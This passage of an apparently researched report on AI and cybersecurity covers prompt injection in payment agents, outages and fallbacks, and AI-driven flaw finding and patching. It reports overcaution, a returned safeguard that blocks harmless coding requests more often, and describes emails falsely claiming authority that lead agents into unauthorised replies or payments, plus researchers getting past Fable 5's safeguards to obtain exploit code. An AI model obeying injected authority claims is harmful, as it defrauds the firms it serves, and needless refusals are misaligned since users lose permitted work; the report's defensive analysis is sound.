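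| A thief steals the agent's payment key | keys that expire within hours, and the daily limit | up to £20,000 a day, and only to listed accounts |
| A thief runs up AI charges on the firm's account | a spending cap set with the AI provider | charges up to the cap |

### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

The latest research suggests that they can limit it but not eliminate it in agents that act freely on other people's messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department really has approved the refund. In the other, a fraudster has written the same words. If the agent cannot check the claim, it must pay with the same probability in both situations. Call that probability q. Then

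chance of paying the fraudster + chance of refusing the honest employee = q + (1 − q) = 1

When an agent cannot tell fraudulent payment requests from honest ones, making it more suspicious makes it pay fewer fraudulent requests but also refuse more honest ones. If it pays 20 percent of the fraudulent requests, it refuses 80 percent of the honest ones, and cutting the first figure to 10 percent raises the second to 90. Both errors can fall only if the agent gets evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of request, for example by asking the head of department.

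Whether such identical pairs exist depends on what the agent can check, and the proof does not establish that they always do. The result is therefore much less discouraging for the catering firm, which can compare every invoice with an order, than for a general assistant that answers all of a manager's email.

Experiments also suggest that existing defences have limits, although *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 papers on defences. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that training models to prioritise trusted instructions reduces the risk but does not remove it. Such training can even make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. When emails falsely claimed authority, it sent unauthorised replies 88 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the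 original model.

Clear instructions help more in some cases. In another test by the same researchers, one email combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, and GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden one in 34 percent of scenarios. The rate fell to zero when the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval. For the older GPT-5.2, it fell from 65 to 12 percent. Buyers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and limit the agent's permissions so that the resulting damage would be tolerable.

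### Guidance a buyer can use

Official guidance increasingly assumes that an AI model's safeguards can fail. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. The guide warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It covers only the testing of agents. The agency's companion guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers agents in daily use.

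OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security advice, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. Organisations can use the list as an agenda for meetings with suppliers. In its report on the test agents, AISI advises organisations to require Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, throughout their supply chains. Basic security matters for AI too, since the Anthropic models gained access through weak passwords and other well-known weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends long-established measures after the Hugging Face intrusion, including close monitoring of the accounts that software uses.

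The contract should set a deadline for disclosing breaches, because other precautions don't help a buyer whose supplier keeps quiet about one. Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after hackers reached Fireworks' development machines in the second breach. Notion learned four days later that the hackers might have seen its customers' data.

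## Planning for the sudden loss of an AI service

An AI service can stop for all its customers even when attackers steal little or nothing. In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI agent to settle 1,000 travel claims a day. The company that runs the agent's model finds an intruder on its servers and can't yet tell whether the intruder altered the model, so it shuts the model down for a week while engineers check. Although nobody attacked the insurer, its claims pile up.

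A regulator could also suspend the model, or the insurer could disconnect the agent as a precaution. A rival planning to install a similar agent may postpone the project for a year.

Governments can also order customers to stop using an AI service. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on government work. The cause was a dispute over contract terms, but if a model's security were compromised, agencies would likewise have to find every place they used it and replace it.

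### The withdrawal of June 2026

The closest real case to a shutdown after a compromise began with a security finding. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company later tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

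On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

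When Fable 5 came back, it had a new safeguard that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Firms that had built Fable 5 into their work therefore had reason to test it again.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Organisations that used Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, so customers could switch to them without changing supplier.

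Some evidence on what users did comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of its traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. The Chinese developer Z.ai's share rose from almost nothing to 6.7 percent, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so it would probably have gained users anyway. Total traffic was also growing, so Anthropic's own traffic fell by only about 5 percent from its peak and remained roughly a fifth above its level before Fable 5 came out. Most of Anthropic's users on OpenRouter apparently went back to its older models.

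Large companies may find it harder to switch AI services than OpenRouter's users, who can often do so by changing one setting. A bank, for example, has to check a new supplier's security, contract and handling of customer data before sending it any work. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Birchall (2026) reports that Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said businesses had no ready alternative to American AI.

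An attack could do more harm than the June withdrawal did. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for most firms to depend on it. The research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited for that reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. An attacker who had damaged Anthropic's systems might have disabled the older models too. Customers would also have had to cancel their access keys and check what their agents had done since the break-in. Still, the withdrawal shows that a widely sold model can become unavailable in every country in one evening and stay unavailable for almost three weeks.

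### Outages without an attacker

AI services also fail by accident, and their providers report that repairs can be slow. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update at OpenAI restarted the program that managed network connections on many servers, cutting them off from the network. The service that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models fell to 75 percent availability, according to OpenAI. Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, so they had to reinstall the software on a large number of machines.

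OpenAI's public log (2025) shows that about six hours passed between the first notice of the outage and the announcement that engineers had found the cause. Full recovery took more than 15 hours. In both this outage and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, an attacker could have slowed the repair.

A defence against attacks made another outage worse. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure provider mistakenly removed network routes during maintenance, disrupting ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. As traffic recovered, the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic started blocking legitimate requests, according to OpenAI (2026). The incident lasted almost seven hours.

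On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within a few hours of one another. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* notes that many reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but that Microsoft's public incident record listed no such failure. OpenAI blamed a routing error. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* says it is unresolved whether the outages had a common cause.

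The overlap matters to anyone who relies on one provider as a backup for another. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT had been available 99.64 percent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 percent, which means about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, both would be down together for

0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours ≈ 0.05 hours

or about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, the incidents logged by the two companies overlapped for 78 minutes. The comparison is rough, because an incident may affect only some users. Still, a buyer shouldn't multiply two failure rates together and treat the result as the risk of losing both services.

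### Concentration among providers

Anthropic alone has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Birchall. Nolan reports that the European Commission and Parliament estimate the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its digital technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The ESRB names France's Mistral as the only prominent AI developer based in the EU.

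These figures show where the technology comes from, but not how much work would stop without it. Surveying firms on whether they use AI would not measure this either, because a florist who drafts adverts with a chatbot would count the same as an insurer whose AI agents settle every claim. Statistical offices could ask firms which tasks they could not complete within a day if their main AI service failed. Many firms would first have to find out where they use AI, including inside products they buy, and the ESRB considers this hard even for financial institutions.

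### Estimating the loss from an outage

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

daily loss = R × h × u

R is the value of the daily output that relies on the service, h is the share of that output that stops without it, and u is the share of the stopped work that firms can't move to a substitute. The hypothetical country with a GDP of $3 trillion produces about $8.2 billion a day. Suppose 10 percent of that output, or $820 million, relies on one AI provider. If 15 percent of the $820 million stops and firms can't move 60 percent of the stopped work, the country loses about $74 million a day.

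The percentages are all illustrative, so the table's second and third cases vary them. In the second, a failure at a shared cloud company disables several AI providers at once. In the third, only one provider fails, but firms have already let go of the staff who used to do the work by hand.

| | One provider fails | Several fail together | One fails, few staff left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that relies on the service, per day | $820 million | $2,050 million | $820 million |
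| Share that stops | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Share of stopped work with no substitute | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Loss per day | $74 million | $292 million | $197 million |

The daily loss should fall as firms find substitutes. Suppose one provider is down for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was. If firms can't move 60 percent of the stopped work to substitutes for the first two days, 30 percent for the next five and 10 percent after that, the total loss is about $480 million. If the share stayed at 60 percent for all 19 days, the loss would be $1.4 billion.

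The share of work that would stop is the hardest number to estimate, and the best evidence comes from software developers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that when Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, developers who belonged to an organisation became about 50 percent less likely to release software over the next two business days. Their total activity on GitHub, the site where they shared their code, showed no systematic change. A later study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was much weaker then, and most of these developers had been writing code without it only months earlier, so firms that hand whole tasks to AI agents in 2026 could lose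 far more.

*AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, offers newer evidence from people who write automated cryptocurrency trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number releasing a new program falls to 67 percent of its usual level, followed by 82 and 66 percent on the next two days. On the third day after the disruption it rises to 123 percent, which *AIDA* attributes to developers finishing and releasing delayed work. But the three weak days add up to a shortfall of 85 percent of a normal day's releases, and the rebound makes up only 23 points of it, so the remaining releases came later or not at all.

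Existing trading programs kept running throughout the disruptions. An AI outage therefore does much less immediate damage where firms use AI to build their systems than where the systems need AI to run, as the insurer's claims agent does. An analyst should estimate the damage for each use separately.

### The cost of waiting

A serious compromise could cost more by delaying AI projects than through the outage itself. Suppose the AI projects that firms in the same country plan for the coming year would add 0.5 percent to GDP, or $15 billion a year. If a compromise leads firms to postpone a third of those projects by six months, the country loses $2.5 billion, about five times the loss from the 19-day outage.

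The $2.5 billion is an upper estimate of the loss from the assumed six-month delay. Some of the projects would have failed, and firms can use the money and staff set aside for them on other work in the meantime. Waiting can also prevent losses if firms use the time to limit what their agents are allowed to do. The loss is real only to the extent that firms postpone projects that were safe enough to go ahead.

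Customers can also switch to another service if they are unsure that a restored one will stay available. In mid-July, the software developer Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users simply because people did not know how long they would keep access to Fable 5. Such switching hurts Anthropic, but the economy loses little if users do the same work with another model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the June order as a step towards normalising such cut-offs of foreign services. If firms expect more cut-offs, they will spend more on fallbacks or use AI for fewer essential tasks.

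### Choosing a fallback

Large European companies had begun to spread their risk before June. Siemens, Renault and Orange told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, Marchandon reports in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Renault added that it was not yet making meaningful use of the Chinese model DeepSeek. A contract with another provider offers little protection until staff have used that provider's models for real work.

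For the insurer, a second provider is probably the cheapest way to keep most claims moving. Providers usually charge by use, so an idle backup costs little in fees. The main expense is adapting the agent's instructions to another model and repeating the tests whenever either model changes. The backup could fail too if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company, or if one government can order both to stop. It may also run short of capacity when thousands of other customers switch to it at once. If the original problem was prompt injection, changing models may not help, since emails written to mislead one assistant have often worked on others.

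A smaller model on the insurer's own computers would keep working through a provider's shutdown, and no government could switch it off remotely. One example is Muse Glimmer, a free model from Meta that, according to Notebookcheck, runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such models do worse than the best cloud models, so the insurer might use one only to sort claims by urgency. The insurer would have to pay for the hardware and for someone to maintain it, and ransomware on its own network could disable the model along with everything else. The choice of models may also be narrow. The head of the French cloud company OVHcloud told Reuters that only Chinese developers still offered impressive open models.

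People are the most independent substitute but also the slowest. If a clerk needs 20 minutes per claim, settling all 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day would take about 42 clerks. The insurer could instead keep ten employees trained to do this work. They could settle 240 claims a day, starting with those from travellers stuck in hospital abroad. Giving each employee one day of practice a month would take 120 working days a year and cost £24,000 at £200 a day. They would also need a copy of the policies and customer records that they could open without the AI system.

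| Fallback | Main cost | What could disable it at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | adapting and retesting the agent | a shared cloud company, a government order, a rush of other customers |
| Local model | hardware, maintenance, weaker results | ransomware on the firm's network, a power cut, a flaw in shared software |
| Manual procedures | training, and slow work during an outage | loss of the customer records, or of the people who know the work |

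All of these fallbacks depend on stopping the agent cleanly. If it stops after paying 400 of the day's 1,000 claims, the clerks need a record of which 400, or they will pay some customers twice. A rehearsal slows work for a day but finds such gaps. The insurer picks a quiet morning, cancels the agent's keys and times how long the staff take to settle the first urgent claim by other means. It should also block the main provider's cloud company, to check whether the backup depends on the same company. After the July outage, OpenAI said it would expand its own tests of this kind, including the loss of a whole region and the failure of services it depends on.

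A small firm that uses AI only to draft letters can skip most of this planning and wait for the service to return. Hospitals, payment companies and others that can't wait should have a manual procedure for their most urgent work, even if they also pay for a second provider. The first few hours matter most for them, and two large providers can be down in the same hour, as happened on 3 September.

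## Using AI to find flaws, fix them and stop intrusions

A firm needs its fallbacks less often if someone repairs its software before criminals attack it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and most of the delay now comes afterward. People still have to confirm that each flaw is real, write and test a patch, and install it on every affected machine. They also have to catch the attackers who get in anyway and repair the damage.

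### Finding flaws and confirming them

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of the search. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had older models such as GPT-4 read code and list suspected flaws, but too many of them were wrong. It now gives an AI agent one file, tells it that the file contains a bug and asks for a test that triggers it. The agent writes and runs the test, and drops any suspected bug it can't reproduce. Many copies of the agent work on different files at once. This method found a bug that had been in the browser for 20 years.

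Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, when it was already using an earlier Claude model. In April, with Mythos Preview, it fixed 423. That is about 17 times the 2025 monthly rate, and the increase from February and March is the sixfold rise that Aldasoro and colleagues cite. Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of the 423 bugs. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the rest with other models and older methods.

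In one April release, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. It rated 180 of them high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs, because Firefox runs websites in isolated processes. Mozilla would generally rather spend time fixing bugs than writing exploits to learn which ones attackers could use. Its monthly count of fixed bugs therefore doesn't measure how many attacks it prevented.

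Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, produced much larger numbers. Anthropic reported that in the first month about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* puts the verified total for April to July at over 129,000 flaws of all severities. Outsiders can't check either figure, because companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

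Anthropic also scans free software itself, and publishes more about that work. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms had checked only 17 percent of the findings and confirmed 94.2 percent of those. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked for all the findings.

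Maintainers have rejected many AI-reported flaws or rated them as less severe than the AI did. The maintainer of curl assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 because they were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The other six were of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

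AI can take over part of the checking. The Times Leader editorial reports that a Microsoft tool needed about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system. At that price, checking all 37,966 of Anthropic's suspected flaws would cost about $137,000. A maintainer would still have to judge whether each confirmed flaw matters in normal use.

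### Writing the patch

High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic expected many more patches, because its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

In November VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares these with another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's own figure is 629 because it counts every reported flaw that has since received a patch, while VulnCheck counts only entries with the status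 "fixed".

The two counts differ in trend as well as total. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between September and November and concluded that repairs had stalled. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629, so repairs were continuing. Still, nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch. Neither count includes Glasswing partners' repairs to their own products.

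AI writes patches less reliably than it finds flaws. Researchers at the password company 1Password asked several models to patch complex, newly disclosed flaws. More than half of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new weakness or did both, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026). Ed Skoudis, head of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, said his team had excellent results when people tested each patch and sent it back for improvement.

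Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read an outsider's report. Anthropic reports that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in three weeks. At Mozilla, though, more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and few free software projects have that many.

### Testing and installing it

Microsoft issues most of its patches once a month. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) counts 163 fixes in April, 621 in July, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company credits AI for the volume. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of October's flaws before the patch.

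Most of the flaws in the October total had been there all along, so the total does not mean that Windows had become less safe. One Windows update contains over a thousand fixes, so the total is also a poor measure of the work for customers. But a company has to test that update with its other software before installing it, and a larger update is more likely to break something.

Each patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare old and new versions of software than to look for unknown flaws (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Publishing a description of a flaw can have the same effect. When VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller used by supermarkets, one of its decoys recorded an attempted attack within 1 hour 40 minutes of the flaws being listed in the US database. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité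 recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) adds that the manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so shops can only take it off the public internet and plan to replace it.

Measured times to exploitation differ because they start and end at different events. Surnow gives 1.5 days from a flaw's disclosure to a usable exploit. VulnCheck measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list of flaws known to be exploited. The median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. A firm should plan for Surnow's shorter time when a machine can be reached from the internet.

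Hurried patching can cause new problems. Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch for problems that its September updates caused, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that patches and configuration changes partly caused the outages of November 2026 (quoted in International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026)).

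A firm can compare the risk of installing a patch untested with the risk of waiting to test it. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 percent chance of stopping a company's card payments, which would cost £600,000. Installing it at once has an expected cost of £6,000. Testing takes five days, and each day an internet-facing server has a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in that would cost £4 million. The expected cost of waiting is £20,000, so the company should install the patch immediately. For an internal server with a twentieth of that break-in risk, waiting has an expected cost of only £1,000, so the company should test first. Installing the patch on a few machines first can reduce the damage from a bad patch without a five-day delay.

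Some machines never receive the patch. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Windows 10 accounted for about 41 percent of Windows desktop web traffic in India in September. Windows 10 users now get security fixes only if they sign up for an extended programme.

### When patches arrive faster than a team can install them

Suppose a hospital group receives 300 patches a month that need separate testing, and its staff can test and install 200. The backlog grows by 100 a month and reaches 1,200 after a year. If the staff work in order of arrival, a patch that arrives then will wait six months. By the sixth month, new patches wait longer than VulnCheck's 80-day median.

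Attackers will exploit only some of these flaws. If they exploit 1.4 percent, about 50 of the year's 3,600 patches fix a flaw that attackers will use. Installing patches in the order they arrive leaves a third of them uninstalled, so about 17 of the 50 dangerous flaws stay open.

The staff could instead rank each month's patches by how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw each one fixes. They would install the top 100 first, then use their remaining time to install 100 of the other 200. If the top 100 fix 80 percent of the 50 dangerous flaws, the staff would close those 40 within about two weeks of the patches' arrival. They would also close half of the other ten.

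| How the staff choose | Patches waiting after a year | Dangerous flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 1,200 | about 17 |
| Ranking that catches half of the dangerous flaws | 1,200 | about 12 |
| Ranking that catches 80 percent | 1,200 | about 5 |

The backlog is equally long in all three cases, so its length is a poor guide to the hospital's risk. If AI tools helped the staff install 300 patches a month, the backlog would stop growing but would not shrink. At 400 a month, they would clear it in a year.

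Official advice has moved towards this kind of ranking. In June CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for patching, Clubic reports, and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are exploiting and machines exposed to the internet. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by October, and CISA had added only 26 of them to its list of exploited flaws. Microsoft is testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the kind of system they affect, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026).

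Ranking flaws has limits, because CISA adds a flaw to its list only after someone has used it in an attack. The ESRB also warns that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one, and defenders who follow a ranking fix minor flaws last.

### What the yearly totals show

Most published flaws get a CVE number, an identifier in a shared public catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next day. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Early in 2026, an association of incident response teams forecast about 59,000 for the year, with an upper bound near 118,000 (Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026)). At October's pace of nearly 17,500 a month, the year would end at about 127,000.

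VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to AI. The records don't show whether he is right, because people who find flaws don't have to say which tools they used. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck could identify only 1,061 flaws as found with AI. The number of CVE numbers also grew because more organisations are now allowed to issue them, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation. One CVE number can also cover many bugs, as when Mozilla used three for 316 bugs in a single Firefox release.

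Estimates of the share of published flaws that attackers exploit vary by source. VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited flaws to its list by mid-November, or about 1.4 percent of the flaws published that year. CISA's list grew by 283, or about 0.3 percent, according to NDTV. Google counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, already more than its 127 for all of 2025. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate the share because the number of published flaws can rise for reasons unrelated to danger.

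Risk can grow even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent, because twice as many flaws would mean twice as many exploited ones. VulnCheck's list grew by nearly 500 in the first half of 2026 and by roughly 860 in the next four and a half months, so the monthly rate more than doubled. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Watching for intruders and recovering

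AI can read far more of a network's records than a security team can, and spot accounts with unusual activity. It is harder to measure how well this works than to count patches. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no widely accepted way to evaluate AI at attack or defence. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic chose this single success, and gives no count of the frauds the model missed or the honest payments it delayed.

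Missed attacks and false alarms both matter because attacks are rare compared with normal activity. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. A system that catches 95 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest payments produces about 19 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 85 staff hours a day, which a buyer can't work out if the supplier advertises only the 95 percent catch rate. A better model that halves the false alarms saves about 42 of those hours, even if it catches no more fraud.

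A useful independent trial would have testers break into real company networks without warning. It would compare similar security teams with and without the AI tool, recording how long each took to cut off the intruder and how many legitimate users it locked out. Irregular's tests of AI models as attackers offer some indirect evidence, since the newest model had barely improved at evading detection.

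Once the system detects an intruder, it can act alone or wait for a person. According to the ESRB, waiting gives attackers more time, but acting alone risks interrupting the firm's own services. Criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move to a second machine, so waiting until morning is usually too late. A firm can let AI disconnect a laptop or suspend an account, since staff can easily reverse a mistake, but leave the decision to stop a payment system to a person on call.

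During recovery, AI can search the logs to identify every machine the intruder accessed and compare backups to find when records began to change. Hugging Face used an open-weight model in its defence, which shows that a firm needs to know in advance which models will carry out such work. People still have to decide which copy of the records to trust. If intruders have altered the logs, the AI's account of the attack may be wrong.

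### Who gains more from AI

Attackers need only one way in. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being open to attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 percent. If AI helps the company cut each machine's risk to 0.05 percent, the chance that at least one is open is still 39 percent. In a divided network, however, getting into one machine does not give an attacker access to the rest.

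Defenders also work under constraints that criminals don't have. The ESRB points to systems that must stay running, rules that require testing before any change, slow suppliers, and old software whose makers gave little thought to security. The National Academies adds that attackers can compress their work into fewer steps, while defenders have to coordinate across teams and systems. Both expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term.

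AI may favor defenders, partly because they can see more of their own systems than attackers can. A company has its own source code and a map of its network, and it can search new code for flaws before any customer runs it. Mozilla plans to scan each change as its programmers submit it. Defenders can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's closed-off processes by tampering with the shared templates that its scripts rely on, so Mozilla locked those templates. When Mozilla later used AI models to look for flaws in the browser, its logs recorded many failed attempts at the same trick.

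Defenders might run out of flaws to fix. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether fixes will slow as bugs become scarcer.

Two separate searches of the same program can give a rough answer:

estimated number of flaws = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

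If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are found by both, the program has about 200 flaws, of which 60 remain undiscovered. If only four are found by both, it has about 2,000. The estimate will be too low if the searches use similar models, which tend to find the same flaws. It also covers only flaws those models can find. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws for Firefox 150.

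In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck knew researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that AI was, for now, helping defenders find flaws more than it was helping attackers. But the data end in June and omit flaws that attackers found and used without anyone noticing.

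Garrity's conclusion is about finding flaws, while the National Academies consider defence as a whole. Defenders may well be ahead in finding flaws but behind in fixing them, since many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to patch critical ones. For a whole economy, the National Academies' near-term judgement is therefore more convincing. They also think defenders could gain a lasting advantage later, because they can see their own systems and monitor them continuously, but only if they invest in doing so.

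Two measurements would help settle the question. The first is the share of newly listed exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication. It was 23 percent in the first half of 2026, down from 29 percent in 2025, and should rise if AI is helping attackers find flaws first. The second is the number of internet-facing machines that still lack a patch when the first working exploit appears. If that number falls while AI keeps improving, defenders are gaining on attackers.

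## Deciding who gets defensive tools and who pays for losses

Many flaws in shared software stay open because a firm that pays for the repair gets only part of the benefit.

### Why firms leave shared flaws alone

Suppose a haulier and a wholesaler use the same free warehouse software, which has an undiscovered flaw. Each can expect to lose £50,000 to attackers who exploit it. Finding and fixing the flaw would cost £60,000.

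| | Cost to the haulier | Cost to the wholesaler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays for a fix | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| The haulier pays alone | £60,000 | nothing | £60,000 |
| They split the bill | £30,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |

A fix would save the two firms £40,000 between them, but neither will pay for it alone. They could agree to split the bill, but that is much harder for 5,000 small users who each expect to lose £200. Together they stand to lose £1 million, yet none would gain by spending even £1,000 on a fix alone.

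AI reduces this problem by making searches cheaper. If the whole job cost £20,000, the haulier would gain by paying alone, though it might still wait, hoping the wholesaler would pay first. A firm that finds the flaw can also repair its own copy and tell nobody. Aldasoro and colleagues see this as a reason for coordinated scanning and information-sharing. Software makers can pay outsiders who report flaws, but most of these programmes are now cutting their payouts, which the economists link to the arrival of frontier models.

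AI developers have put some money into open-source software. Besides the usage credits for Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits cover model use, but they don't pay for the time maintainers need to check and repair flaws.

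### Four ways to give out powerful models

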